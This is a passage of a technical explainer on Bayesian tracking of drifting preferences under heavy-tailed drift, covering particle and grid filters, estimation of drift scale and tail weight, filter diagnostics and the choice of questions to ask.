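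The formula minimises an upper bound that may be far above the actual error. The bound allows for the worst case, where every step goes in the same direction. Steps in a random walk partly cancel, so longer windows do better. The square-root rule for the sampling error is an assumption about how well the system can learn a fixed preference, and comparisons with obvious answers would violate it.

The bound also doesn't cover Cauchy drift, because Cauchy steps have no maximum size. If the estimate is roughly the average of θ over the window, its staleness under Cauchy drift of scale γ has a Cauchy distribution with scale γ(L − 1)/2. The average staleness is therefore infinite for any window longer than one answer, although the median is finite (0.8 in the running example, for a window of 17).

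Choosing L to keep the median error low would give a window of about six answers, which is too short to learn much from. Any fixed window suits jumps poorly, because the system should use all the answers since the last jump and no earlier ones, and that number grows until the next jump. Change-point models adjust the window in this way.

### BECON's tests under drift

Bui and Huynh built a controller for simulated robots and buildings that must balance several objectives within a cost limit. At each step it receives a stated preference and a stated budget, either of which may be noisy or out of date. A recurrent neural network estimates both from the recent history and gives a measure of uncertainty. The controller then blends the stated and estimated values, relying more on the stated ones when the network's uncertainty is high.

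The controller had higher average utility than three existing methods on all eight tasks with drifting preferences and budgets. Its margin over the next best method ranged from under 1% on the building task to 32% on a humanoid robot. However, it also won on every task when preferences and budgets stayed fixed, so part of its lead under drift probably comes from being a better controller in general.

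The results also provide little evidence about learning from choices. In the formal model, rewards and costs don't depend on the person's preference, so the only direct evidence about the hidden preference is the series of stated preferences. The network has to filter noise from that series, which is easier than inferring weights from yes-or-no answers.

The drift was also mild. According to the formula, the weights move towards a newly drawn random target at each step, so they keep returning to the average target. At ρ = 0.01, their standard deviation is only about 7% of the targets'.

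### Forgetting in one direction

When only one taste changes, a window or a discount also discards information about the others, which the system then has to relearn. *PEARL* proposes a method that forgets selectively.

The method is a contextual bandit, a learner that picks one option at a time and sees the reward only for that option. A small neural network describes each pairing of user and option by a list of 128 features, g, and predicts a rating between 0 and 1. The learner also stores a matrix that works like a covariance. Each observation shrinks the uncertainty along g, as in a Kalman filter. If the prediction error e is larger than the user's recent average, the learner then adds

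η e² g gᵀ

to the matrix, where η is a constant. This restores uncertainty mainly along the direction in which the prediction failed. A cap keeps uncertainty from exceeding its starting level. When a user's recent errors are large, the learner also tries uncertain options more often.

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. Under moderate drift, the method scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating and 2.5 points higher than the best rival neural bandit. It beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating. Models that didn't learn during the test scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random, which scored 0.537.

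The experimenters created the drift themselves. Their mathematical analysis models it as an inversion of a user's ratings, which turns the best response into the worst. This immediately causes large errors, which suits a method triggered by errors. The paper proves that the error average reaches half its new level after a single interaction. But the latest error makes up 70% of that average at the chosen setting, so one careless rating has nearly the same effect as a real change. The method added uncertainty in about 40% of interactions.

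The method's task is also easier with ratings than it would be with comparisons. Suppose the same trigger were applied to the diner, whose θ has been at 0, so every prediction was 50% and every error was 0.5. After θ jumps to 4, the diner keeps picking the hotter dish, the predictions improve, and the errors get smaller. The trigger never fires, although the estimate of θ is still far too low. Keeping the sign of each error would help, because if the predictions are still close to 50%, ten positive errors in a row have a probability of only about one in a thousand without a change.

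## Can the drift rate and the tail weight be learned as well?

Every filter so far was given the drift scale γ and the shape of the drift steps. In a real system both are unknown, and both affect how soon the filter infers that a taste has changed. In the earlier example, a diner's θ starts at 0, takes one step and then stays constant, and the diner picks the hotter dish every time. The table gives the exact probability that the step was larger than +1.

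| Drift steps | After 7 answers | After 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, γ = 0.03 | 37% | 77% |
| Cauchy, γ = 0.1 | 63% | 89% |
| Cauchy, γ = 0.3 | 80% | 94% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, same median step as γ = 0.1 | 6% | 19% |

After ten answers, even a tenfold change in γ makes only a moderate difference, but replacing the Cauchy tails with moderately heavy ones still reverses the conclusion.

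### Why particles lose a constant

The obvious approach is to give each particle its own value of γ alongside θ, but this eventually leaves the filter with no uncertainty about γ, whether or not the answers justify it. The program draws the γ values from a prior at the start, and resampling then favours the ones that fit the answers. Because γ has no drift, no later step creates new values, and each round of resampling can only remove some. With 1,000 particles and multinomial resampling after every answer, only one starting value is left after about 2,000 comparisons, on average, even if the answers contain no information.

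Kantas, Doucet and colleagues (2015), in *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models*, explain why θ doesn't have the same problem. In many models, the current value of a moving quantity depends less and less on its distant past, so old sampling errors fade. Errors in a constant accumulate because its value carries over unchanged from one step to the next.

### Letting the constant move

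Kitagawa's self-organising model of 1998 treats the unknown constants as part of the hidden state. *SMC^2* (Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos, 2011) reports that the filter typically diverges quickly if these constants never move. A common fix is to add small artificial steps to them. If the program adds a Gaussian step of standard deviation 0.05 to log γ after each comparison, the sum of the steps over 100 comparisons has a standard deviation of 0.5, enough to change γ by a factor of 1.65 without any evidence. Shrinking the steps over time reduces this effect. Kantas and colleagues say that such methods can work well in practice but need a lot of tuning, and that their bias is hard to quantify.

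For preferences, the movement in γ may be partly real. Someone who has just moved abroad may change tastes quickly for a few months and then settle, and a fixed γ would describe that person poorly.

Liu and West proposed a correction in 2001 that stops the artificial steps from widening the belief. Let g be a particle's value of log γ, and let ḡ and s be the mean and standard deviation of g over all particles. The new value is

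g_new = a·g + (1 − a)·ḡ + s·√(1 − a²)·z,

where z is a standard Gaussian draw and a is slightly below 1. The first two terms pull each value towards the mean, which reduces the variance to a²s². The noise adds (1 − a²)s² and restores it to s².

The mean and variance stay correct, but the shape of the belief changes. Suppose half the particles have γ = 0.01 and half have γ = 1. With a = 0.9 and no new evidence, ten updates shrink the gap between the two groups to 35% of its original size on the log scale, and the noise fills the gap with values that no answer supported.

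### Keeping totals instead of values

If a program had all the past drift steps, it could calculate the posterior of γ directly and draw new values from it at any time. For Gaussian steps with a suitable prior, it needs only the number of steps and the sum of their squares, as *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* (2016) shows. These are sufficient statistics, meaning they contain all the information in the steps about γ.

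Storvik's 2002 filter stores these totals in each particle. Before each drift step, it draws a new γ from the posterior implied by that particle's totals, so it never runs out of distinct γ values. It then moves θ, weights the particle by the likelihood of the answer, resamples and updates the totals.

Cauchy steps have no fixed-length summary of this kind. However, if the program also draws r, the random factor in the variance of a Student-t step, it can use totals again. Lopes and Polson (2016), in *Particle Learning for Fat-Tailed Distributions*, do this for observation errors, and the same algebra works for drift. After n steps ε_1, …, ε_n, the posterior of γ depends on n and on the sum of ε²/r. The posterior of the degrees of freedom k is

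p(k | r_1, …, r_n) ∝ p(k) · [(k/2)^(k/2) / Γ(k/2)]^n · exp(−kB/2),

where B is the sum of log r + 1/r over all steps. Each particle therefore needs only three totals to learn both the scale and the tail weight. The answers don't enter these formulas, because they depend on γ and k only through θ.

Lopes and Polson use a version called particle learning, which Lopes, Carvalho and colleagues describe in general form in *Particle Learning for Sequential Bayesian Computation* (2010). It resamples the particles by how well they predict the new observation, moves them, and then draws the constants. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation* (2015) explains that this combines Storvik's totals with the order of steps in the auxiliary particle filter.

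The totals still depend on each particle's whole history, and resampling leaves the particles with fewer and fewer distinct histories. Chopin, Iacobucci and colleagues (2010) demonstrated this with a simple case in *On Particle Learning*. At each step, every particle updates its running average with a new standard Gaussian draw, and the program resamples the particles uniformly. The exact distribution of the average after t steps is Gaussian with variance 1/t. With 10,000 particles, they report a complete lack of fit between the particles' averages and this distribution by step 500.

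The error is smaller than that description suggests. In their set-up, the centre of the particles is typically off by 0.07 of the exact standard deviation after 100 steps (the length of the running example), 0.16 after 500 and 0.46 after 5,000. In a more realistic test on mixtures of Poisson distributions, particle learning agreed with a long-run sampler on short series but broke down between 5,000 and 10,000 observations.

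### A test with a known answer

Kantas and colleagues tested the method on a linear Gaussian model, in which the hidden value is ρ times its last value plus Gaussian drift, and each reading is the hidden value plus Gaussian noise. Running a Kalman filter at every point on a fine grid of constants gives a nearly exact posterior for comparison.

In the first test, both the drift variance and the noise variance were unknown, with true values of 1. A filter with 5,000 particles processed the same 50,000 readings in 100 separate runs. After about 15,000 readings, the estimates of the drift variance began to differ sharply between runs. At the same time, each run's posterior became too narrow, covering on average only a small part of the range that the exact posterior covered, so someone who ran the filter once would have seen a precise estimate and no sign that it was unreliable.

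Their second test is closer to the diner's case, where a comparison with θ near 0 is roughly as informative as a reading with noise of standard deviation 2. In the test, the drift had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise a standard deviation of 1, so most of each reading was noise. The unknowns were ρ and the noise variance. Even with 10,000 particles and at most 5,000 readings, the estimated posteriors for ρ were consistently inaccurate, while those for the noise variance were better. Kantas and colleagues say this difference remains unexplained. With 1,000 readings, more particles helped, but a method that repeatedly reprocessed the whole record gave steadier results for the same amount of computation.

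### The Cauchy-drift test

Erol, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The Extended Parameter Filter*, extend Storvik's approach to models without fixed-length totals. Their filter approximates the log density of each step by a polynomial in the unknown constant and stores the polynomial's coefficients. One of their tests used Cauchy drift:

θ_t = ρθ_(t−1) + ε_t,

with a known Cauchy scale of 1 and direct readings of θ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10. The only unknown was ρ, the autoregressive coefficient, whose true value was 0.7. A bootstrap filter with 50,000 particles failed to learn it. The Liu–West filter didn't converge with 100 particles and converged slowly with 10,000. The extended parameter filter converged quickly with only 100.

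The prior made the task very hard for the rival filters. It was Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so the true value was 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. Only about 24 of the bootstrap filter's 50,000 starting values would be within 0.05 of the true value, and a filter with 100 particles would almost certainly have none that close.

The success of the new filter is also difficult to explain. Its polynomial for the Cauchy log density comes from the series

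log(1 + v²) = v² − v⁴/2 + v⁶/3 − …,

which converges only for v between −1 and 1, and half of all the drift steps are larger than that. At v = 5, the logarithm is 3.3, but the tenth-order polynomial gives about 1.9 million. The approximation therefore treats a jump of 5 as impossible, although one step in eight is at least that large. Erol and colleagues show the results only as plots and don't discuss this.

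They state that Storvik's filter can't handle the model because the necessary totals don't exist. But they do exist with the random variances r, since ρ is then the slope in an ordinary regression with Gaussian errors. This method seems safer for Cauchy drift than the polynomial. The test doesn't show whether γ or the tail weight can be learned, because the filter was given both.

### A filter for every candidate

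A more reliable method is to run a separate filter for each candidate value of γ. A filter's normalising constants Z_t multiply to the probability of all the answers so far, and that product is the evidence for its γ. SMC², the method of Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos, uses particles at both levels:

1. Draw M values of γ from the prior and start a particle filter with N particles for each.
2. After each answer, multiply each candidate's weight by its own filter's estimate of Z_t.
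3. When a few candidates carry most of the weight, resample them. Then propose a new γ near each one, run a new filter for it over all the answers so far, and accept or reject it in a Markov chain Monte Carlo step.

Step 3 creates new values of γ without distorting the posterior, even though the inner filters only estimate the probabilities. But the program has to reprocess every answer from the first, so each refresh takes longer than the last. *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) points out that the older alternative, particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, has to run again after every new answer. Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos doubt that any general method can keep both its error and its computation per observation constant.

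This hardly matters for a hundred comparisons. At the speed of Kitagawa's particle filter, an ordinary update with 500 candidates and 1,000 particles each would take about 0.06 seconds, and a refresh after 100 comparisons would take about 6 seconds.

With a single utility parameter, the program can instead use grid filters, which calculate Z_t without random error. Combining 15 values of γ with five tail shapes gives 75 filters, which need about 6 million multiplications per comparison on the grid with widening cells. The program never resamples, so the filters don't degenerate.

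A system with a complete record can also choose the γ that makes all the answers most probable. Kitagawa fitted his drift models this way. When the likelihood is hard to maximise directly, the expectation–maximisation algorithm alternates between smoothing θ under the current constants and re-estimating the constants from the result. Kantas and colleagues found the algorithm fairly accurate on series of 100 to 10,000 readings, with 25 rounds and up to 22,500 particles. The online version needed more than 10,000 observations to converge, far more than a diner will provide.

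Maximum likelihood gives only one value, which is risky when the record is short. If a diner's first 30 answers show no sign of change, the best-fitting γ may be 0, and a filter with γ = 0 can never detect a later change.

### How much the data reveal about the tail

Even with perfect computation, the data may not determine the tail weight. Lopes and Polson simulated direct readings from a Student-t distribution with k = 4 degrees of freedom and tracked the posterior of k. The likelihood was fairly uninformative for the first 150 readings. After 200 readings, values above 10 still had noticeable probability under a uniform prior, and the posterior settled near 4 only after about 500.

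The estimates of k also depended on the prior. With samples of up to 100 readings, a uniform prior pushed them far above 4, because large values of k are almost indistinguishable from one another and together receive a lot of prior probability. A prior that favours small k reduced this bias.

Rejecting Gaussian tails is much easier than measuring heavy ones. Lopes and Polson calculate that, on average, about 22 readings from the same distribution are enough for strong evidence against a standard Gaussian, and about 60 are needed against a Gaussian with the best-fitting width.

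A tracking system doesn't observe the steps themselves, and Kitagawa's 500 readings of a trend with jumps show how much information is lost as a result. The table, from *Emperical Study on Various Symmetric Distributions for Modeling Time Series*, gives the best-fitting scale and the resulting log-likelihood for each shape b of the Pearson family.

| Shape b | Best-fitting γ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
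| 0.55 | 0.0000004 | −742.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.0000016 | −742.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.00013 | −741.9 |
| 1.00 (Cauchy) | 0.0059 | −742.2 |
| 1.50 | 0.051 | −743.7 |
| 2.00 | 0.10 | −745.2 |

As b goes from 0.55 to 1, the log-likelihood varies by less than 0.8, while the fitted scale changes by a factor of about 13,000. A heavier tail with a smaller scale produces jumps about as often as a lighter tail with a larger scale, and the noise hides the small steps that would tell them apart.

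The usual 95% interval for b includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum. Here it runs from below 0.55 to just above 1.5. The interval contains both b = 1.5, where the filtered mean of θ exists, and b = 1, where it doesn't, so 500 direct readings are not enough to determine whether expected utility is defined.

The fits at b = 0.75 and b = 1 also give the same rate of steps larger than 0.2, about one in 50. But steps larger than 10 occur about once in 360 steps under the first fit and once in 2,700 under the second. The data favour the first fit by odds of only 1.3 to 1.

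### Why comparisons reveal even less

One of Kitagawa's readings gives as much information as at least 4 comparisons, so matching his data would take 2,000 comparisons if the diner stays nearly indifferent between the options, and many more if the diner has strong tastes. The tail weight also depends on the size of large jumps, which comparisons barely reveal.

At a fixed feature difference, the system therefore mostly learns how often large jumps occur. Many combinations of γ and b give the same frequency, as in Kitagawa's data, and the system can't easily use the answers to distinguish them. Smaller feature differences would help measure the largest values of θ, but only if the system asks such questions soon after a jump.

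Even the frequency of large jumps is uncertain for one person. In the running example, about two steps in 100 exceed 3 in size. If the system identified such jumps perfectly and counted two in 100 steps, the 95% interval for the expected number would still run from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. If the tail is known to be Cauchy, this corresponds to γ between about 0.01 and 0.34.

### Fix it, average over it or pool people

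The simplest option is to fix the tail weight and report how much the results depend on it. The table at the start of this section is one such check. If a recommendation is the same under Cauchy steps and Student-t steps with 3 degrees of freedom, the tail weight doesn't matter for that decision. If the recommendation differs, further comparisons may settle the decision before there are enough of them to estimate the tail weight.

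A system can also average over a few values, weighting each model by how well it predicted the answers. Suppose it gives equal initial weight to Cauchy steps with γ = 0.1 and to the Student-t steps in that table. Ten hotter choices in a row are about 8.5 times as probable under the Cauchy model. The averaged probability of a jump is then 82%, compared with 89% under the Cauchy model alone and 19% under the Student-t model alone. The answers mainly show that the Student-t model makes jumps too rare at that scale, not which tail shape is right, so the average should include several scales for each shape.

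Lopes and Polson compared a few fixed values for the degrees of freedom on 954 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 2007 to 2010. Before the financial crisis, 5 fitted best. When the crisis came, higher volatility accounted for the extreme returns in their model, and the evidence shifted towards 10, which gives lighter tails. It began to shift back afterwards. The best tail weight thus depended on what else in the model could vary. In a preference model, a blunder rate or a changing γ could have the same effect.

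The third option is a hierarchical model, which learns from many people. Each person has their own γ, drawn from a population distribution that the system also estimates. Everyone can share one tail weight. With 200 diners and 100 comparisons each, the running example would produce about 420 steps larger than 3. If the system could count them, it could estimate their average frequency to within about 10%. Duffield and colleagues pooled more simply, by fitting one drift rate to all the players in a sport.

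The system should not give everyone the same γ if it is meant to learn the tail weight. Suppose each person's drift is Gaussian, but some people change much faster than others. The pooled steps then have heavy tails, even though nobody's own steps do. If the variances follow an inverse-gamma distribution across people, the pooled steps follow a Student-t distribution exactly. To distinguish people who change quickly from people who make rare, large jumps, the system needs enough answers from each person to see whether large steps cluster in the same people. It can then start a new diner with the population's tail weight and distribution for γ, and adjust γ as that diner answers.

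## How can a tracker be checked, and what have tests on preference data shown?

A tracker can be wrong because it approximates the posterior badly or because its model doesn't fit the person. Simulated answers can reveal bad approximation because the programmer knows the true θ, but checking whether the model fits requires a real person's answers.

### Checks on the weights

The effective sample size (ESS) is the easiest check to compute, but it only measures how even the weights are. It can stay high when every particle is in the wrong place, or when almost all the particles descend from one starting value. A program can detect the second problem by giving each particle its own label and counting how many labels survive the next 20 comparisons. If few survive, the tracker's estimates may be unreliable for tastes that recent questions haven't covered.

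A filter that uses its own proposal may also assign enormous weights to particles it rarely draws. The Pareto tail diagnostic checks for this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 95 when there are 1,000 particles. The fitted shape k measures how heavy the tail is when the chance of a weight above w falls as w^(−1/k). If k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, and statisticians usually distrust the results if k is above 0.7.

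The diagnostic can miss a heavy tail because it uses only the weights the filter has drawn. For example, the standard Gaussian proposal described earlier for Cauchy steps of scale 0.1 has a theoretical shape of k = 1, well above the limit. But a particle must move by more than 3.8 to get a larger weight than one that stays put, and in 87% of runs with 1,000 particles, none moves that far. In those runs, the largest weights belong to particles that barely move, and no weight exceeds 8. The fitted shape is then negative, which wrongly suggests that the proposal is safe.

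### Repeated runs and exact answers

Rerunning a filter with new random numbers and more particles shows how much its output depends on chance, such as how many particles happen to follow a jump.

Close agreement proves little if all the runs have the same fault. Suppose an analyst uses the Gaussian proposal for ten runs with 1,000 particles and ten with 10,000. At a given drift step, the chance that any of the 110,000 draws lands beyond ±5 is only 6%, so the runs will probably agree on a posterior that leaves out large jumps.

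When there is only one utility parameter, an analyst can check a tracker against a nearly exact posterior computed on a grid with widening cells. The result depends on how agreement is measured. Suppose the exact posterior puts 3%, 2%, 2%, 8%, 20%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% in nine cells, and a particle filter has no particles in the first cell but gets the other eight in the right proportions. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities is 0.996, although the missing 3% could be the chance that the diner no longer likes spicy food. It is more informative to compare cumulative distributions, as Kitagawa did, or the quantiles that the system will use.

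Comparing a particle filter with a grid filter can't detect a bad model, because both use the same one. Success with one feature also doesn't show that the particle filter can handle four, where it has to represent how tastes for different features are related.

### Simulated people

Simulation-based calibration tests a filter on many invented people:

1. Draw a starting value and a path of θ from the model.
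2. Simulate answers along that path.
3. Run the filter, and record what share of its final posterior lies below the true final θ.
4. Repeat, for example 1,000 times.

If the filter is exact, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each tenth should contain about 100 of the 1,000 results, give or take 9. If the posterior is Gaussian and the filter reports half the correct standard deviation, the lowest and highest tenths will contain about 260 each. The check works under Cauchy drift because it uses only ranks, which exist even when the mean doesn't. Filtering 1,000 records of 100 comparisons would take about 12 seconds at the speed of Kitagawa's particle filter.

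However, a filter that ignores every answer and always returns the model's initial prediction would also pass. Calibration shows that the stated uncertainty is accurate, but a calibrated filter may still have learned nothing from the answers.

Even an exact filter looks badly calibrated when the analyst examines only simulations where θ has just jumped. Just after a jump from 0 to 4, the filter correctly still puts most of its probability near 0, so the true value lies far out in the tail of the posterior. The analyst can safely split the results by a feature of the answers, such as whether the latest one was surprising, because an exact filter is calibrated for every possible series of answers.

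An analyst can test how a filter handles jumps by planting one at a known time and comparing the filter's recovery with that of an exact filter. *A Drift Homotopy Implicit Particle Filter Method for Nonlinear Filtering problems* (2021) includes a roughly similar example, which uses numerical readings rather than choices. The hidden state flips from near 1 to near −1 after about 150 steps. An auxiliary particle filter and an ensemble Kalman filter, which updates a set of samples with Gaussian formulas, both failed to follow the flip, with mean squared errors of 0.63 and 1.36 respectively. Three filters that steer their particles towards the new reading had errors of 0.005 or less. One of them took 0.1 seconds, compared with 9.4 for the auxiliary particle filter.

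### Scoring predictions in advance

The remaining check scores the system's predictions of real answers. The system records the probability it gives each option before an answer arrives, and then computes the log loss. The total loss over all the answers is the negative log of the evidence used to compare candidate drift scales. A model that describes the person badly will eventually have a higher total loss than a better one.

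Telling two filters apart by their scores can take many comparisons. Suppose the diner picks the hotter dish 80% of the time, and one filter predicts 80% while another predicts 90%. The expected difference in their total scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 210 answers, so a record of 100 comparisons may not separate two filters even when one is clearly worse.

The score also barely changes with the size of θ once θ is large. Comparing two filters by score is fair only if both face the same questions. A system that picks informative questions will mostly ask ones whose answers it can't predict, so its score will look worse than that of a system that asks obvious ones. Reserving a few randomly chosen questions for scoring avoids this problem.

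### A particle filter checked against a grid

Stanley and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a particle filter with a full grid on a preference model. In their games, a chooser picks between two splits of money. The utility parameters include weights on the chooser's own payoff, the other person's payoff, and inequality in either direction. They simulated 50 choosers and 50 predictors over 20 games. Each predictor started from the same prior and updated either a grid with nine cells per parameter or a set of particles sampled from that grid.

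The tests used one to nine parameters and set the number of particles at 5% to 95% of the grid. The correlation between the final posteriors exceeded 0.993 in every case, and the particle filter was typically several orders of magnitude faster.

The largest models, with nine parameters, needed about 19 million particles, which is 5% of the 9⁹ (about 387 million) cells in the grid. The result therefore doesn't show that a filter with a few thousand particles can handle nine parameters. With two parameters, 5% of the 81 cells is only four particles, too few to reproduce a spread-out posterior cell by cell. The high correlations therefore probably show that the two methods agreed more on where the posterior lay than on its shape.

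The test was also easier than tracking drifting, heavy-tailed preferences. The simulated choosers' preferences never changed, so the filter never had to find a new value, and the priors were Gaussians cut off at fixed bounds, which rules out heavy tails. Stanley and colleagues later used the particle filter on data from people predicting one another, but only for models too large for the grid, where they had no exact posterior to check it against.

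### Learning a ranking one person at a time

Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, estimate a ranking instead of utility weights. The Mallows model assumes a consensus ranking ρ, and gives a person's ranking r a probability proportional to

exp(−α d(r, ρ)),

where d is a distance between rankings and α measures how closely people follow the consensus. Many people give only part of their ranking, such as their top three or a few comparisons. The method is a version of SMC², with candidate values of α and ρ on the outer level and particles for each person's unseen ranking on the inner one.

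In one test, researchers simulated people arriving one at a time and compared the final estimates with those from a long run of a Markov chain sampler that processed all the data at once.

| Answers per person | People | Sequential method | One batch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking of 10 items | 1,000 | 16.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Top 3 of 10 items | 200 | 14 to 17 minutes | 5 seconds |
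| Four comparisons among 5 items | 200 | 2.0 minutes | 7.3 seconds |

The sequential method gives a posterior after every person, whereas the batch method has to start again each time. In a separate test with up to 90 people, the total time for repeated batch runs grew with the square of the number of people, while the sequential method's time grew almost in proportion to that number when rankings were complete. When rankings included only the top three, the sequential method's time grew faster than that of the repeated batch runs, because it needed more and more inner particles to cover the missing parts of the rankings.

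With comparisons, the sequential method also slightly but systematically overstated how much people agreed. Over 30 simulated data sets with a true α of 0.3, its average estimate was 0.329 (95% interval ±0.002), compared with 0.308 (±0.002) for the batch sampler. An analyst could not have detected this error from a single run on one data set.

A more elaborate proposal guessed a person's missing ranks from the current consensus. In the top-three test, it took about ten times as long as random guessing and was no more accurate overall. Better-informed proposals are worthwhile only if they take less computation than using more particles.

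Sørensen and colleagues also ranked 16 Formula 1 drivers from 68 races over three seasons, using 100,000 outer particles. They repeated the run with different random seeds and got essentially the same results. But the model treats every race as a noisy reading of one fixed ranking, so agreement between seeds can't show whether the drivers or their cars changed. They used their real preference data, including 60 people's comparisons of 15 beaches, only to time the step of the algorithm that lists every ranking consistent with a person's answers. For one person, this step took 137 seconds after 13 comparisons, which is far too long to wait between questions.

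### Rewards that change

Research on changing rewards mostly uses behaviour rather than answers to questions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and that a changing reward makes this worse because the ambiguity arises at every time step. It criticises earlier methods for assuming Gaussian random walks or other restrictive models, or for needing to know the number of distinct reward settings in advance. Its method favours explanations with few switches. This resembles a mixture of no change and rare jumps, although the method identifies rewards and doesn't track a posterior.

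Several studies follow animals, whose goals may change as they get tired, full or curious. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), dynamic inverse reinforcement learning describes an animal's reward as a blend of a few maps of its surroundings, with weights that vary smoothly over time. The paper instead proposes discrete switches between reward functions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers reward weights that change over time. It starts with simulations, where the true rewards are known, then moves on to mice, whose true rewards can't be observed.

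For human preferences, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) comes closer to the diner's case. In its model, a person has several moods, each with its own reward function, and may switch between them depending on what happened before. In autonomous driving, for example, a passenger may want a different style after a close call. The system learns the moods and the switching rule together from linked series of choices, and it actively selects which choices to offer. A small set of moods is easier to track than a continuous θ with Cauchy steps, but it can't represent a taste that no one has shown before.

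*Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) similarly assigns each person one of a few possible preference orderings. The orderings stay fixed, but the paper cites related methods in which the hidden type changes over time. If there are only a few types and the system knows how each type answers, the diner's three-value table is already an exact filter for such changes.

*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) also analyses how well an algorithm follows a reward that jumps at random between several settings. The algorithm infers the reward from the steps that other learning programs take, and its constant step size lets it follow changes, much like Elo's constant K. It doesn't model the jumps, so it has to trade off fast recovery against a steady estimate.

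*PEARL* includes a test with more gradual change than its main experiments. Over three passes through the data, 75% of users moved towards the inverse of their original ratings, then held steady for seven more passes. In 20 repeated runs, all the methods declined sharply during the change. By the end, the selective-forgetting method scored 3.6 points higher than a method that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. The paper deliberately excludes drift that continues indefinitely as unrealistic. That is reasonable for people, but the test therefore gives little evidence about how well the methods would track a random walk. The changes it does test still end in a reversal of the users' original preferences.

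### Asking questions that can locate a large θ

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of filter. Suppose the hotter dish costs extra, and the price difference reduces its utility by c. The diner then picks it with probability

σ(θ − c).

The Fisher information in an answer is p(1 − p), where p is this probability, and it is largest when c equals θ. For a diner with θ = 10, an answer at c = 10 gives about 5,500 times as much information as an answer at c = 0.

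In the earlier example of a long gap, the belief before the questions was a Cauchy centred on 0 with scale 10, and θ had jumped to 8. After the diner chose the hotter option twenty times in a row at equal prices, the 95% interval ran from 3.2 to 320. The table shows the exact posterior if the system instead sets each price near the current posterior median and the diner always gives the answer that is more likely at θ = 8.

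| Extra price c | Dish picked | Median of θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hotter | 10 | −0.7 to 255 |
| 10 | milder | 4.1 | −1.4 to 10.5 |
| 4 | hotter | 6.5 | 2.2 to 11.2 |
| 7 | hotter | 8.3 | 4.9 to 12.0 |
| 8.5 | milder | 7.4 | 4.5 to 10.0 |

Five answers locate θ far better than the twenty easy ones. The refusal at c = 10, which such a diner would almost never give at equal prices, also ensures that the posterior has a mean until the next drift step.

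Prices also help detect jumps. If θ rises from 0 to 4, a hotter choice at c = 0 only about doubles the odds in favour of the jump, while one at c = 2 multiplies them by 7.4. When answers in both directions are counted, each answer typically multiplies the odds by 4.6 at c = 2, compared with 1.8 at c = 0. But while θ stays near 0, an answer at c = 2 gives less than half as much information about small changes as one at c = 0. A tracker should therefore mix questions where c is near its current estimate of θ with some where c is further away.

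The calculation assumes that the system knows how much the diner dislikes paying. If it doesn't, the price at which the diner switches gives only the taste for heat relative to that dislike. The system can separate the two by offering prices on both sides of the switching point, because the choices of a diner who dislikes paying more change more sharply with price. The diner must also expect to pay, which some respondents in the red knot survey apparently did not.

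Some questions can't separate two motives, whatever the payoffs. If two people divide a fixed sum, giving more to the poorer one always also reduces inequality, so the choice can't show whether the giver is generous or dislikes inequality. Stanley and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games.

### Letting the system choose

A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. Merker and colleagues compute it from samples of the posterior. For a comparison, let p_i be the probability of a hotter choice under sample i, and let H(p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p, in bits. With M equally weighted samples, the estimated gain is

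H(average of p_i) − average of H(p_i).

The gain is large when each sample makes a firm prediction but the samples disagree. An older rule, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should rule out the most possible weights. If the two dishes in a question are identical, each answer has a probability of 50% under every θ, so the rule wrongly counts either answer as removing half of the total probability, even though the information gain is zero. In the simulations of *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), information-gain questions were also easier to answer and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

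The formula works only with a varied set of samples. Suppose θ is equally likely to be −10 or +10 for a feature the diner has not yet been asked about. One question would settle which value is right, so the true gain is almost exactly 1 bit. If resampling has left only particles at +10, the estimated gain is 0. The system will then never ask the question that could correct the error, and a rule that stops asking when the gain is too small will stop too early. With few samples, the estimate is too low on average even before a complete collapse. Two independent samples give an average of 0.5 bits, because half the time they agree by chance and the estimate is 0.

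Asking some questions at random protects against this, as does widening the belief about a feature before choosing questions. Merker and colleagues did something similar for robots that had first learned from demonstrations. They discarded what the robot had inferred about features the demonstrations had neglected, so that choosing questions by information gain would target those features. In simulation, this raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. A tracker could do the same for a feature whose weight may have jumped.

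In some simulations, the robot also told the person which neglected feature to think about. When only one feature was neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because focusing entirely on that feature meant the answers no longer contained information about how to balance it against the others. In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, both the focused questions and the explanations helped significantly, but the experimenters had given the participants their goals.

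In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) combine question choice with a particle filter to estimate how popular each of seven products is in a population. Each question lists some of the products, and a respondent picks one with probability proportional to its popularity, which extends the Bradley–Terry rule to longer lists. People may refuse to answer long lists, so the method multiplies each question's information gain by the estimated chance of an answer. Fukuda and Inoue simulated 100 questions with 2,000 particles.

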